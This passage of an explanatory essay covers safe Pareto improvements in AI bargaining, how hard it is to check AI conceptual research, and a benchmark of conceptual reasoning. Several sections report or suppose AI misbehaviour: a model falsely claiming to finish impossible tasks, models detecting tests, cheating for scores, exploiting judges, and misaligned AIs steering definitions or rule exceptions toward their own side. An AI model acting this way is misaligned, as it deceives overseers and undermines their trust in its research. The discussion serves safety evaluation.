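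The theorem assumes that players are certain their counterparts won't become less accommodating in response to the added fallback. The informal defence is that the fallback gives a counterpart no more than it would already get by conceding, so the counterpart has no reason to bargain harder. DiGiovanni's agenda reports a problem that Lukas Finnveden found with this defence. Algorithm 2 offers the fallback to any opponent that uses the same kind of algorithm, however aggressively it bargains, so an opponent has little to lose by bargaining harder.

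To see the size of the effect, suppose that the assistants in the meeting example could also toss a coin between slots 1 and 2, which is worth 2 to each on average, and that player 1 would certainly accept this. Player 2 could instead hold out for slot 2, which player 1 would accept with probability q. Without a fallback, holding out is worth 3q on average, which beats the coin toss only if q is above 2/3. If player 1 offers slot 3 as a fallback, holding out is worth 3q + (1 − q), which beats the coin toss whenever q is above 1/2. A player 2 who thinks that q is 60% will therefore hold out only if player 1 offers the fallback.

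The theorem is still true, because it applies only to players who are certain that this won't happen. A machine-checked proof would have listed that certainty as a condition, and the kernel would have accepted it like any other condition. Finnveden's objection came from considering what the algorithm rewards an opponent for doing. That is ordinary game-theoretic reasoning, but it concerns whether the theorem's condition is believable, which is part of its adequacy.

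Under the proposed repair, Player 1 would offer the fallback, slot 3, only to an opponent that bargains no harder than it would have without the offer. In the example, an opponent that held out would then lose the fallback, and the threshold would rise back to 2/3. DiGiovanni thinks this is probably straightforward but has not yet confirmed that it works formally. A proof assistant would be useful here, since the question is exact once someone has written down the new algorithm.

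The repair also works only if each program can verify what the other would have done against a different opponent. It does not answer a second objection, which is that agents may base their demands on crude information, such as whether the other side uses SPIs at all, for fear that an opponent could exploit a more detailed response. An agent that refuses SPIs might then bargain harder against everyone who accepts them. Threatening to withdraw a fallback would not deter such an agent, because it never qualified for one.

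### How often SPIs exist

*Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026) studies how often SPIs exist, and changes the definition again to do so. Earlier papers assumed that players ignore dominated options and treat isomorphic games alike, then proved that certain pairs of payoff tables give an SPI. The new paper defines its main kind of SPI directly by those tables. After dominated options are removed, the new game must be isomorphic to the old one, with no payoff lower and at least one higher.

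This makes SPIs much easier to compute, but it also removes the assumptions about how people or AIs play from the formal statement. A Lean version of the earlier theorems would include those assumptions as conditions, while the new version would omit them, so a reader would have to learn elsewhere that the word "safe" depends on them. The paper does explain this and refers to the earlier work for the justification.

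It also gives the players new powers, such as paying each other. One example is a version of Chicken, the game in which two drivers head towards each other and each can dare or swerve. Here, Player 2 can also concede, which is strictly dominated and gives the players payoffs of 8 and 0.

| | Original payoffs | Payoffs under the SPI |
|---|---|---|
| **Both dare** | −9, −9 | −2, −2 |
| **Only player 1 dares** | 5, 1 | 5, 3 |
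| **Only player 2 dares** | 1, 5 | 3, 5 |
| **Both swerve** | 3, 3 | 4, 4 |

Every new payoff is half the old one plus 2.5, so the games are isomorphic. The players write down "dare" or "swerve" and have promised to act on the result. If only player 1 writes "dare", player 2 concedes and player 1 hands over 3 of the 8 points. If both write "dare", they hold a lottery that ends in a real crash 5 times out of 12. They could agree not to crash, but daring would then be less risky and they might play differently. The SPI therefore relies on two people keeping a promise to crash when neither wants to, and the mathematics assumes they can make such promises.

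Outsiders can take over some of these losses. In a symmetric version of Chicken without the third option, the players' payoffs add up to −18 if both dare and to 6 otherwise. The players can sell a contract that pays its holder 24 if both choose "dare" on paper. They then avoid the real crash but pay the holder, so each still ends up with −9. A buyer who expects each player to dare one time in six will pay up to 24/36, or 2/3, for the contract, and the players split the money. Sauerberg and Oesterheld prove that an SPI of this kind exists in almost every game in which the players' payoffs don't always add up to the same total, if somebody will buy the contract. They also have to assume that the buyer can't influence the players, because the buyer profits when both dare.

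The other methods were tested on 50,000 random two-player games of each size from 3×3 to 9×9 options, with every payoff drawn independently from the range 0 to 1. Token games with payments, or with promises to destroy some of one's own payoff, produced SPIs more often than earlier methods and led to larger gains, and payments helped most. Letting players rule out options that are worse than some random mixture of others raised the share of games with an SPI by 11.3% to 53.4%, depending on the method.

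These figures compare the methods fairly, but they don't measure how often an SPI would be available in a real conflict, where payoffs are not independent random numbers. They also count an SPI as existing whether or not the players could agree to use it. Sauerberg and Oesterheld found separately that allowing payments tends to make it harder to bargain over which SPI to use, because the players can then also argue about how to divide the gains. Oesterheld and Conitzer's original method produces fewer SPIs and tends to leave the players with less to argue about.

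## Why an AI's conceptual work is hard to check

Kovařík and Finnveden found their objections to work on safe Pareto improvements (SPIs) by thinking about whether the models fit, and other researchers judged the objections the same way. Researchers would have had no better way to check those models if an AI had proposed them. Much research on AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what their developers intend, is similarly hard to check. *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (Carlsmith, 2025) argues that which parts of that research people can safely hand over to AI depends largely on how well they can evaluate the results.

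### Research that nobody can test

In some research, people only have to check whether a number improved, such as how well a language model predicts text from the internet. Normal science, Carlsmith's term for fields such as biology and physics, takes more judgment, but experiments keep correcting the ideas. Mathematics also fits in this category, because formal methods are a strong check even when people apply them by hand. In conceptual research, neither experiments nor formal methods help much. People reach a view by thinking and arguing about the question, and they have no known answer to compare it with.

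This definition classifies work by how people evaluate it, whatever kind of thinking produced it. Einstein's theory of relativity was a conceptual breakthrough, but it doesn't count as conceptual research because physicists could check it with mathematics and observations. A question can also stop being conceptual. People could once only argue about whether AI systems might deceive the people training them, but more capable models have made parts of that question testable.

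Cooperative-AI theory includes both mathematical proofs and conceptual research. Carlsmith counts attempts to formalize agency as conceptual research, along with work on how to reason about mathematical facts one hasn't yet worked out. Such work can contain many theorems, but no theorem shows that a formal notion of an agent is the right one.

People have a weak record of evaluating conceptual research, as the long disagreements in philosophy and politics suggest. Philosophers agree more about which papers are good than about which conclusions are true. That might be enough, since the aim is for AI to produce research as good as that of the best human experts, but Carlsmith finds the remaining disagreement worrying.

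The proposal is to automate experimental research first and use it to improve evaluation methods. For example, researchers could plant mistakes in philosophical arguments and test whether people who had missed them could find them with an AI's help. The same test would work on a bargaining model with a bad assumption planted in it. It would measure how well reviewers find the kinds of mistakes somebody already knew how to make, but the results may be weak evidence of how well they would find a flaw nobody has thought of.

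### Objections and replies

Some readers of the essay thought its categories were unnecessary because only the difficulty of verifying work matters. Carlsmith agreed that this is what ultimately matters, but replied that we also need to know what makes work easy to verify, and that experiments and formal methods are among the main things that do. This is why two parts of the same theory paper can differ so much in how easy they are to verify. Still, some conceptual claims are easy to check once somebody has made them; Kovařík's example of the caravan and the robbers takes a few minutes of arithmetic.

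Another objection was that experimental science also depends on conceptual work. One reader had found two figures for how long neurons take to reabsorb certain signalling chemicals, about 1 millisecond and about 10. Repeating both experiments would only have confirmed both numbers. The reader's explanation was that one experiment had instead measured how quickly the chemical clears from the gap between two neurons. Carlsmith agreed that science needs this kind of thinking, but said that people can test such an explanation once an AI suggests it.

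Two correct theorems reach opposite conclusions about whether "always cooperate" is a safe Pareto improvement (SPI) in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Anyone who reads the definitions can confirm that the theorems cover different sets of programs, but no experiment shows which set a theory of AI bargaining should use.

Omissions are harder to check. If somebody asks an AI whether a model is missing anything important and the AI names a gap, they can usually check whether the gap is real, but if it says the model looks fine, they have nothing to check. The reader who raised this had shown models to chatbots that praised them and failed to mention a basic confusion. Even if every insight an AI offers is correct, the user can't tell from those insights how many others it missed.

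Carlsmith replied that, unless an AI is deliberately holding back, other fields have the same problem. Engineers who ask an AI for a more efficient neural network can test each design it suggests, but not the ones it didn't think of. Another participant proposed a more modest standard, that the AI should mention the considerations it knows about and not be much worse than human researchers at raising important ones.

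The modest standard is sensible, since people leave things out too, but the comparison with engineering is less convincing. A company that overlooks a better neural network will probably find out when a competitor's model does better. If a bargaining model ignores the possibility that people will choose tougher delegates, nobody will learn of the omission from a competitor's score, so someone has to think of that possibility.

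### Honest mistakes that add up

Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute argue in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) that AIs with no hidden agenda could still convince their developers that a dangerous new AI is safe. They call a task "fuzzy" if it has no clear criteria for success. Some fuzzy tasks are easy to judge. For example, people can tell whether a photograph shows a bus, even if they can't state the rule they use. The danger comes from fuzzy tasks that people systematically misjudge. Nineteenth-century physicists, for instance, widely believed without good evidence that light travels through an invisible medium called the aether.

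Developers train AIs partly on human approval. Collecting more ratings averages out many of the raters' unrelated mistakes, but if the raters share a blind spot, the AI learns to produce work that looks right to people who have it. The errors that remain are then the ones its reviewers are least likely to notice. Bowkis and colleagues expect other difficulties. AIs may make mistakes that no person would make and that reviewers therefore don't look for, produce more work than anyone can review carefully, and eventually use arguments that people can't follow.

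Correct results can also add up to a wrong conclusion. Suppose ten papers each give some evidence that a new AI is not scheming, meaning covertly pursuing its own goal. To use invented numbers, say the probability of scheming was 50% beforehand and each paper halves the odds. If the papers are independent, the probability falls to about 0.1%. But if all ten rely on the same assumption, and there is a 20% chance that it is false and the papers therefore provide no evidence, the probability is still about 10%.

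Several papers on SPIs assume that players treat isomorphic games alike. An AI could prove another hundred theorems from that assumption, and the theory would look better supported even though none of them would be evidence that real delegates behave this way. Asking the AI to pick out the few most important results would make the literature easier to review, but people would then have to trust its judgment of what is important.

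Bowkis and colleagues argue that AI errors will be harder to find than human ones, but they haven't measured this, and human researchers also share assumptions and blind spots. Some of their reasons are better supported than others. Copies of one model do share their training, but the claim about arguments that people can't follow is a forecast.

"Not scheming" is also a weaker condition than "honest". The paper's definition allows isolated cheating, and the paper cites OpenAI's finding that GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have completed an impossible coding task in 29% of samples. People can expose that kind of falsehood by running the code, but a false claim to have considered every reasonable definition would be much harder to expose.

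### When the direct test is too dangerous

In most sciences, a bad idea eventually leads to a prediction that fails. Griffin's note *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities*, written for colleagues at the AI Security Institute, explains that alignment researchers may not be able to wait for that, because the most direct tests are often the most dangerous. For example, giving a new drug to patients shows whether it works, but a patient may die if it doesn't. Testing the drug in a petri dish is safe but may not show what it does in a person.

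Businesses can often find tests of conceptual work that are both fairly safe and fairly direct. A company may struggle to judge a document about its culture, but it can use the document and see what happens to profits. If the document is bad, the company loses some money and tries again. Alignment can't be tested this way, because nobody can release a misaligned AI far more capable than people, watch the resulting catastrophe and then correct the design. Safer tests are doubtful too, because an AI trained to produce research that looks good to reviewers may learn only to make it look good. Griffin leaves open whether researchers can find tests of alignment that are both fairly safe and fairly direct.

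The most direct test of an SPI would be a dispute between powerful AIs that could end in war. The Center on Long-Term Risk plans to have current models negotiate in simulations instead, but DiGiovanni finds it unclear how well the results will apply to future AIs. The problem is much smaller for everyday uses. If two scheduling assistants adopt an SPI that doesn't work, someone misses a meeting and the designers learn from the failure. But the Center is interested in SPIs mainly as a way to prevent disasters, and nobody can safely test the framings meant to do that.

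### How a true theorem can mislead

In an invented example, two shipping companies use AI agents to divide ten berths in a port each year. In four years out of five, the agents agree on five berths each. In the fifth year the talks fail and all the berths stay empty, so each company averages four berths a year. An AI assistant, asked for a better procedure, proposes letting company A's agent choose a division that company B's agent must accept. The assistant calls a procedure "harmless" if neither company can end up with fewer berths than it gets when talks fail, and it proves that its procedure is harmless.

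The proof is valid because failed talks leave both companies with no berths, and no agreement can leave either company with fewer. Lean would accept it, and the formal statement would match the assistant's definition exactly. But A's agent can now take nine berths every year and leave B with one.

The definition conveniently assumes that the procedure should be compared with failed talks. Compared with its usual average of four berths, B is much worse off. The assistant also left out a better rule that is "harmless" by the same definition. If the port gave each company five berths whenever talks failed, neither would have to accept fewer than five. The proof makes both faults harder to notice, because a manager who hears that a computer has verified the procedure as harmless may not ask what "harmless" means.

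An assistant that secretly favoured company A might have chosen this definition to help that company, but an assistant with no stake in the matter might have written the identical text because bargaining theory often uses failed talks as its starting point.

The choice of comparison matters in real theory too. Sauerberg and Oesterheld ask whether both players in Chicken would benefit from agreeing to let chance decide who dares and who swerves. With the payoffs in the previous section, a fair coin toss gives each player 3 on average. In the game's symmetric equilibrium, each player dares one time in six and gets about 2.67, so both do better with the coin toss. But if player 1 would otherwise have dared while player 2 swerved, player 1 would have got 5, and so does worse on average by agreeing. An AI could therefore prove that the coin toss benefits both players, or that it doesn't, by choosing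 what to assume would have happened without it.

Asking the players wouldn't settle this, because each has a reason to claim it would have dared. Safe Pareto improvements (SPIs) are meant to make this choice unnecessary, but someone then has to judge whether the players would treat the new game like the old one.

### Would a misaligned AI sabotage research on SPIs?

The Center on Long-Term Risk argues that a misaligned AI has no clear reason to do so, since SPIs benefit everyone. DiGiovanni makes this argument cautiously and adds that the Center will still keep the risk in mind. The argument is a good one for the basic idea of SPIs, because an AI that expects to get into conflicts has something to gain from making them less destructive, whatever its goals are.

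The argument is weaker once researchers have to choose between SPIs. In the version of Chicken with payments, the players' payoffs add up to 6 unless both dare, but the best available total is 8. One SPI gives player 1 two more points in every outcome and leaves player 2's payoffs unchanged. Another does the reverse. Both meet the definition because neither player is ever worse off. An AI that expected to be in player 1's position would have no reason to sabotage the research, but would have a reason to steer researchers towards the first SPI.

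Surrogate goals can shift bargaining power as well. *Surrogate goals and private information* (2019) treats extortion as a bargaining problem. Let T be the victim's loss if the extortionist carries out the threat, C the extortionist's cost of doing so, and α the threat's credibility, from 0 to 1. If the victim pays R, the victim is better off by αT − R than if bargaining fails, and the extortionist is better off by αC + R. The Nash bargaining solution, a standard rule for dividing such gains, chooses the payment that maximizes

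(αT − R)(αC + R),

which is R = α(T − C)/2. The cheaper the threat is to carry out, the larger the payment.

In the power-grid example from the previous section, damaging the grid would cost the extortionist 10 and erasing the worthless file would cost 9. If the threat is fully credible and the AI running the grid treats either loss as 20, the payment rises from 5 to 5.5 when the extortionist threatens the file instead. If erasing the file costs only 5, the payment rises to 7.5. The grid's owners may still be better off, because the grid survives if the AI refuses to pay. But an AI that expected to make threats would benefit if researchers recommended surrogate goals that cost very little to attack.

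Research on SPIs may also affect the rules developers set for their AIs. DiGiovanni discusses a rule that an AI may never change its values without human approval. If a war between AIs killed everyone, no human could approve a surrogate goal, so the agenda suggests an exception for surrogate goals when the AI cannot reach any people. A misaligned AI that wanted to change its values for other reasons would want that exception to be as broad as possible.

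The argument about incentives applies even less to research on who should commit first or when an agent should give in to a threat. The answers often help one side at the other's expense, so an AI that expects to be on one side has a stake in them. The Center's agenda includes some of this research, such as studying what happens when one agent can influence others by announcing its commitment first.

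An AI with no reason to sabotage the research can still be wrong. DiGiovanni's informal impression is that current models are mostly poor at conceptual reasoning about SPIs, even with plenty of background material. The Center wants AI assistants to be able to notice, for example, when a document confuses different meanings of "what you would have done without SPIs". In the port example, a similar confusion between what happens when talks fail and what usually happens was enough to make the assistant recommend a procedure that hurt company B.

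### Judging the framing itself

Somebody should judge a framing before many theorems depend on it. Bowkis and colleagues warn that if AIs invent their own measures of alignment, a flaw in a measure will carry over into all later research that tries to improve on it. A flaw in a definition can spread the same way. Every later theorem about "harmless" procedures would leave out what company B used to get, and correcting the definition would mean revising them all.

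People usually judge work partly by where it came from. Carlsmith gives the example of a detective who believes Bob's alibi because it is detailed and consistent. The detail is evidence only because Bob would find such a story hard to invent, but a superintelligent Bob could invent one easily. Similarly, a carefully motivated definition from a colleague suggests that the colleague has thought about the alternatives. An AI can write an equally careful motivation for almost any definition, so the motivation is weaker evidence that the definition is good.

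Evidence about the AI itself can partly make up for the difficulty of checking its work. Researchers can study how it behaves on easier questions whose answers they know, or examine its internal workings for signs of deception. If they could establish that it was trying to help, they would only need to look for honest mistakes. But a sincere AI may share its reviewers' blind spots, and good behaviour on easy questions may not carry over to hard ones.

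Another approach is to break the judgment into smaller ones. For example, "Should we compare the procedure with failed talks?" is much easier to discuss than the vague question "Is this a good definition of harmless?" Bowkis and colleagues point out that experts will still disagree on some of the smaller questions, but splitting the task helps as long as each part is easier to judge than the whole.

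A second AI could also look for a procedure that meets the definition and still hurts somebody. In the port example, it would soon find the nine-to-one division of berths, and any reader could confirm the problem at a glance. If it found nothing, the reader would learn much less, especially if the second AI was a copy of the first.

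## Measuring how well AI judges conceptual arguments

People who cannot easily check an AI's conceptual work can still measure how well the AI handles conceptual questions in general. In August 2026 Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, published an index for this that it had built with Anthropic. Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2026), in *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index*, combine three tests into one score, on which 0 corresponds to random guessing:

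| Test | What a model does | Size | Weight | Estimated ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **DTBench** | answers multiple-choice questions about decision theory | 407 questions | 20% | about 100 |
| **ACCoRD** | gives probabilities and preferences that should fit together | 567 constraints | 20% | 100 |
| **LMCA** | rates arguments against a text | 1,461 arguments against 560 texts | 60% | about 85 |

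The ceiling for the whole index is therefore about 0.2 × 100 + 0.2 × 100 + 0.6 × 85 = 91.

### How each test works

DTBench is like an ordinary exam, with questions about situations in which an agent's decision is evidence about what similar agents will do. In an invented example, an AI plays the Prisoner's Dilemma from the first section against a near copy that makes the same choice 90% of the time. Evidential decision theory judges an action by what one should expect on learning that one has taken it. Cooperating then has an expected payoff of 0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × 0 = 2.7 points and defecting 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 4 = 1.3, so the theory recommends cooperating. Causal decision theory counts only what the action causes. The AI's choice doesn't change the copy's, and defecting earns one more point whatever the copy does, so this theory recommends defecting.

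Philosophers disagree about which theory is right, but what each one recommends here can be calculated. DTBench scores only questions with a definite answer. Random guessing gets 40% of them right, according to Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress. DTBench also has 130 unscored questions that test which theory a model favours.

ACCoRD asks a model for related opinions in separate conversations and checks whether they are compatible, so nobody needs to know the right answers. Let A be the claim that rival companies will let their AIs read each other's code, and let B be the claim that those AIs will cooperate. A is true whenever A and B are both true, so P(A) ≥ P(A and B). If a model gives A a probability of 20% in one conversation and "A and B" a probability of 35% in another, it has broken this constraint, and at least one of the numbers must be wrong. AI models generated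 nearly 14,000 constraints of 18 types, and the index uses the 567 that the researchers checked and approved.

LMCA, the largest part of the index, deals with questions that have no agreed answer. *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2025), an earlier description of LMCA, argues that people agree more easily on the quality of an argument than on the conclusion of a debate. Few philosophers expect to settle whether utilitarianism, the view that one should bring about the most well-being overall, is correct. But philosophers can agree that an objection about infinite populations is reasonable, and that it becomes nearly irrelevant if the text it attacks discusses only finite populations. The paper's examples of conceptual questions include whether a formalization faithfully represents an intuitive concept, which is a large part of what adequacy means.

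Experts rate each objection from 0 to 1 on seven scales. *Centrality* is how much the text's case would weaken if the claims under attack were false, and *strength* is how far the objection succeeds against those claims. Their product measures how much of the text's case the objection removes. Suppose a text argues that two AIs will cooperate if they can read each other's code or if a contract binds them, and that each condition independently has a 50% chance of holding, which makes cooperation 75% likely. An objection to code-reading has a centrality of 1/3, because ruling out code-reading would lower the likelihood of cooperation from 75% to 50%. If the objection only halves the chance of code-reading, its strength is 0.5 and the product is 1/6. The other scales cover correctness, clarity, irrelevant material, whether the objection addresses a single issue, and overall quality.

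One text in the dataset is an attempt to derive a moral conclusion from purely factual premises. The argument is that Aunt Dahlia believes that Bertie ought to marry Madeline, and all of her beliefs are true, so Bertie ought to marry Madeline. One objection is that the first premise already contains an "ought". Three experts gave this objection overall ratings of 0, 0 and 0.05, because that premise is only about what somebody believes. A second objection is that the other premise contains the moral claim, because it implies that people ought to do whatever Aunt Dahlia thinks they ought to do. It received 0.95, 1 and 1. Claude Opus 4, Anthropic's leading model in mid-2025, gave the first objection 0.9 and praised it as insightful.

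Epoch AI explains that a model's LMCA score is the correlation between its overall ratings and the experts' average, multiplied by 100. Correlation ignores scale, so a model that squeezed every expert rating proportionally into the range from 0.4 to 0.6 would still score 100. A high score is therefore not enough for someone using the model to check a framing, who has to know whether an objection is fatal or only the worst of several minor ones.

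### The scores so far

As of 10 August 2026, Claude Opus 5 had the highest score, 73.6 (95% confidence interval ±2.1). Scores had risen roughly linearly since late 2024, with no sign of levelling off. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, the company released a more capable model on 1 September, so 73.6 may no longer be the record. But greater general ability doesn't guarantee a higher score. Claude Fable 5 led Anthropic's models on many other benchmarks at the time but scored below Opus 5 on this one.

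Fable 5 answered 98% of the DTBench questions correctly, so that test has little room left to show improvement. The best models are still well below the ceiling on the other two tests. Cooper and colleagues loosely estimate that LMCA will start to saturate around August 2027, and they are very unsure when ACCoRD will. Perfect results on DTBench and ACCoRD would contribute only 40 points to the index, so Opus 5 must have scored at least 56 on LMCA.

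Models have nearly mastered working out the answer to a single well-posed question, but ACCoRD shows that they still produce conflicting probabilities. Logic determines exactly when two probabilities conflict, so models' failures are not limited to open questions. In cooperative-AI theory, a model might therefore calculate correctly what a definition implies and still give incompatible judgments about whether the definition is any good.

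Part of the gap on LMCA may come from how researchers use the models. *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* found that the extended "thinking" modes of 2025 models helped little or not at all, possibly because developers trained those modes mainly on mathematics and code. But *Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge* reports large gains from training Qwen 3.6-27B, a fairly small open model, on a few hundred expert-rated objections. The training closed about half of the model's gap to Claude Opus 4.8 on objections it had not seen. In one longer training run, its ranking error fell from 0.111 to 0.053, close to the 0.050 that Opus 4.8 had reached in a separate small test.

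In the same experiment, Qwen before training gave a score of 0.9 or higher to 29% of the AI-written objections that the expert had rated 0.1 or lower, compared with 10% of equally bad objections written by people. After training, both figures were zero. The comparison exaggerates the problem somewhat, because the dataset's creators had used AI judges to pick out AI-written objections, including some that the judges overrated. Even so, an untrained judge seems prone to overrating fluent writing, which matters because an untrusted AI defending a bad definition would write fluently.

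### Whose judgment the score reflects

Emery Cooper, a researcher at Redwood, rated all but 16 of the 1,461 arguments, so "agreement with experts" largely means agreement with Cooper for most of the dataset.

Four to six people independently rated about 50 arguments, then discussed them for seven or eight hours. Most large disagreements shrank to 0.3 or less. On a measure that combines the scales, the first ratings by Cooper, an expert in the group, differed from the group's final average by 0.123, while those of GPT-5, the best model at the time, differed by 0.169. After Cooper double-checked most of the ratings, the difference fell to 0.077. This improvement was about as large as the initial gap between Cooper and GPT-5. The figures are rough because there were so few arguments, and they slightly favour Cooper because the final average includes Cooper's own final ratings.

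One proposal was that the state should force every district to match the country's ethnic proportions, and the objection to it was that people have a right to choose where they live. Four raters scored the objection between 0.13 and 0.70 overall, mainly because they disagreed about whether anyone making such a proposal would already have taken that right into account. The group did not resolve this disagreement. Objections to definitions would often raise the same problem. For example, researchers who write about programs that read each other know that real AIs may not be fully readable, so an objection that points this out is correct but may tell them nothing new.

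The raters are also colleagues with similar interests. Oesterheld proposed surrogate goals and co-wrote several of the papers on safe Pareto improvements (SPIs), and Finnveden, who found the flaw in the fallback offer, rated some of the arguments too. They are well qualified to judge work on SPIs, but a high score on that subject would partly show that a model's judgments match their outlook. A model that correctly identified a flaw they had all missed would lose points for it. Cooper did go back over the largest disagreements with the strongest AI judges, so there is some chance that such a flaw would be recognized.

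A model might also score well by recognizing who wrote an objection instead of judging its strength. Cooper and colleagues warned in 2025 that the AI-written objections in the dataset were disproportionately weak, while the long ones the researchers wrote were almost always strong. The trained Qwen model kept its advantage on reworded objections, so it had not simply memorized phrases, though subtler cues could survive rewording.

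Even a perfect judge of objections might be poor at inventing definitions. In the port example from the previous section, seeing that the nine-to-one division is a problem takes much less imagination than thinking of the better rule for failed talks. LMCA can also test how well a model writes objections. The model adds a new objection to a text that already has a few rated ones, and a second model rates the new objection using those as a guide. The index doesn't yet include this test, which would measure criticism rather than the invention of a better definition.

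### Consistent, skilled and honest

A model can satisfy every constraint in ACCoRD and still be wrong about everything. For example, it can assign 99% probability to a false claim A and 98% to "A and B". Oesterheld's *A preliminary experiment regarding consistency as a measure* suggests that consistency is only weakly related to good judgment. He had models rate 398 objections and reworded versions of them, then compared the size of each model's rating changes with its ranking errors on LMCA. He divided the changes by the overall spread of the model's ratings so that a model couldn't look consistent by giving everything the same rating.

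Inconsistency and ranking error had a correlation of 0.38 across 32 models, after one extreme case was removed, and 0.24 across 116 combinations of prompts and settings for a single model, GPT-5 Nano. GPT-4.1 Nano was among the most consistent models, yet its error in the 2025 ranking on LMCA was 0.173, the same as for random guessing. Rewording is a simpler test than most of ACCoRD's constraints, so the link may be stronger for those constraints. But a low consistency score seems more informative than a high one, because some of an inconsistent model's answers must be wrong.

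None of the tests measures honesty. An AI that judges arguments well when tested could still misjudge them on purpose when it has a stake in the answer, and it might be able to tell when it is being tested. In *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own*, Rodriguez (2026) reports that OpenAI's model Astra could tell about half the time that researchers were testing it. Training on scores could make this worse. In lectures published as *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (2026), Christiano argues that current methods produce models that pursue high scores and increasingly cheat or lie to get them. *Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge* likewise predicts that models trained to get high scores from an AI judge will find ways to exploit it.

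Greater skill could even make a dishonest AI more dangerous. Proponents of improving conceptual reasoning hope it will help safety research before AIs acquire more dangerous abilities. They acknowledge that it could also help AIs scheme, but expect the benefit to be larger. williawa (2026) expects the harm to be larger, arguing in *A Basic Case Against Differentially Accelerating Conceptual Reasoning* that today's AIs are already somewhat misaligned and that poor conceptual reasoning is much of what keeps them from scheming. The index can't settle this dispute, because a scheming AI and a helpful one could get the same score.

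### Applying the tests to a framing

Ratings like those in LMCA could help a researcher sort objections to a proposed framing. If several AIs produced 200 objections to the port assistant's definition of "harmless", a judge trained on expert ratings could put the most serious ones first. LMCA's rubric is useful for this because it gives little or no credit to generic complaints. "The definition may overlook something" would get a strength rating near 0, while "company B usually gets four berths and could now get one" would get a high rating. The researcher would still have to read the best objections, and sorting would not reveal any that the AIs had missed.

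The claim that objections are supposed to attack has to be written down first, because the rubric tells raters to read a text fairly literally. Kovařík's objection that SPIs encourage people to choose tougher delegates has no force against the theorem, which compares outcomes for fixed strategies, and would deserve a 0. The same objection is central and strong against the claim that SPIs would leave real developers no worse off. If an AI submits only the theorem for review, its framing could get excellent ratings because the submission leaves out the claim that matters.

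Consistency tests can use a proof checker's results. If a definition of "harmless" is adequate, every procedure that meets it must actually be harmless. The probability that the definition is adequate therefore can't be higher than the probability that any given procedure that meets it is harmless. Lean can certify that the procedure allowing a nine-to-one division meets the port assistant's definition. Suppose the assistant says there is an 80% chance that the definition is adequate and, in a separate conversation that avoids the word's technical meaning, a 10% chance that the procedure is harmless to B. The two answers conflict. The test does not show which is wrong, but if the AI defended its definition by raising the 10%, it would have to claim that losing three of four berths does B no harm, which people can easily reject.

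Another check is to swap the companies' names and ask again. An AI that secretly favoured company A might approve the procedure when A's agent chooses and object when B's does. The swap would catch a crude bias like this, at least if the AI didn't recognize the test. It wouldn't catch an AI that had picked the wrong comparison, because that AI would give the same bad answer both times.

### What a test of definitions would need

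A high score on LMCA or DTBench doesn't show that a model can judge a new definition of "agent" or "safe". A test for cooperative-AI theory, such as one now planned for SPIs, would have to pair each definition with a purpose. A model that gave the same verdict on the CliqueBot result whether it was used as a counterexample or as a design for AI-run charities would be failing to consider its purpose, even if the model's comments on the mathematics were correct.

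The test should include good definitions as well as flawed ones, or a model could score well by always objecting. Researchers should also present a framing with several known gaps and count how many the model mentions without a hint. Published cases are a natural source, but a model may remember the published objection. To check for this, researchers could alter the definition so that the objection no longer applies. For example, Finnveden's objection would not apply to a fallback that an opponent loses by bargaining harder, so a model that still raised it would be reciting from memory.

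To measure invention, the test could describe an informal idea and ask the AI for a definition, and people would then look for small cases where the definition fails. Passing would be weak evidence, since a definition can hold up in small cases and still produce no useful results. In mathematics it can take a century to find out whether a conceptual breakthrough was a good one, a problem discussed in Patel's interview *Grant Sanderson*. That is too long for a benchmark, so much of the answer key would have to rely on expert opinion.

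Those experts should include people who did not propose any of the definitions, and they would need a lot of time. Rating a short text and objection for LMCA takes about 5 to 15 minutes. At 15 minutes per rating, three people each rating 500 objections would need 375 hours in total, and mathematical definitions would take longer. A much smaller test would be too imprecise to distinguish most leading models. If a model judged 40 out of 50 definitions correctly, the 95% confidence interval around its score of 80% would be about ±11 points.

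To test an AI's honesty, researchers would have to vary its stake in the answer. They could ask it to judge the same bargaining definition three times, telling it once that it will later act for the side the definition favours, once that it will act for the other side, and once that it will act for neither. If its verdicts shifted, researchers would have reason to distrust its framings. Steady verdicts would be weaker evidence of honesty, because the AI might not believe what the researchers told it.

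## Should human researchers move from proofs to framing?

Few people work on cooperative-AI theory, so how they spend their time matters. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Summer Update 2026* (2026) reports that very limited capacity is holding back its research on safe Pareto improvements (SPIs). One proposal is that people leave proofs to AI and concentrate on framing. This is good advice for many routine proofs, but as a general rule it depends on several claims about AI and people, some much better supported than others.

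### The argument for moving

The argument starts from the claim that AI can soon supply most of the proofs the field needs. First Proof (2026), a project that tests AI on problems mathematicians have solved but not yet published, reported in October that the best of five systems had solved nine of ten problems. Between them, the five solved all ten. Each problem had a solution of at most 12 pages, which is enough to prove many theorems about programs that read each other's code. An AI pipeline had already re-proved 40 of 45 such theorems on its own.

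AI does much worse on famous open problems. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI gave a model about 4,000 major open problems and released results on 372 of them. Of those results, 63% were complete solutions, which is about 6% of the problems tried. Cooperative-AI theory also has some hard problems, such as several pairings of programs that remain undecided because they depend on an open question in logic.

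The next claim is that people can accept an AI's proof without trusting the AI. A proof assistant makes this possible, but somebody still has to read the theorem's statement. Leech and colleagues report that 42% of OpenAI's results came with a complete proof in Lean, and that four days after the release nobody had confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems.

The argument also assumes that AI is worse at framing than at proofs. Klowden and Tao give two reasons to expect this. Developers can't easily score the motivation for a result or the choice of a strategy, so they have less to train on. Published papers also tend to present the successful proof and leave out how the researchers got there. But nobody knows how large the gap is. Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) say in *First Proof Second Batch* that they have no concrete proposal for measuring whether AI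 can produce useful definitions and frameworks.

People are worse at recognizing a good framing than a valid proof. For example, the theorem about DiGiovanni and colleagues' bargaining algorithm was correct, but the algorithm had a flaw that Finnveden noticed only after it was published.

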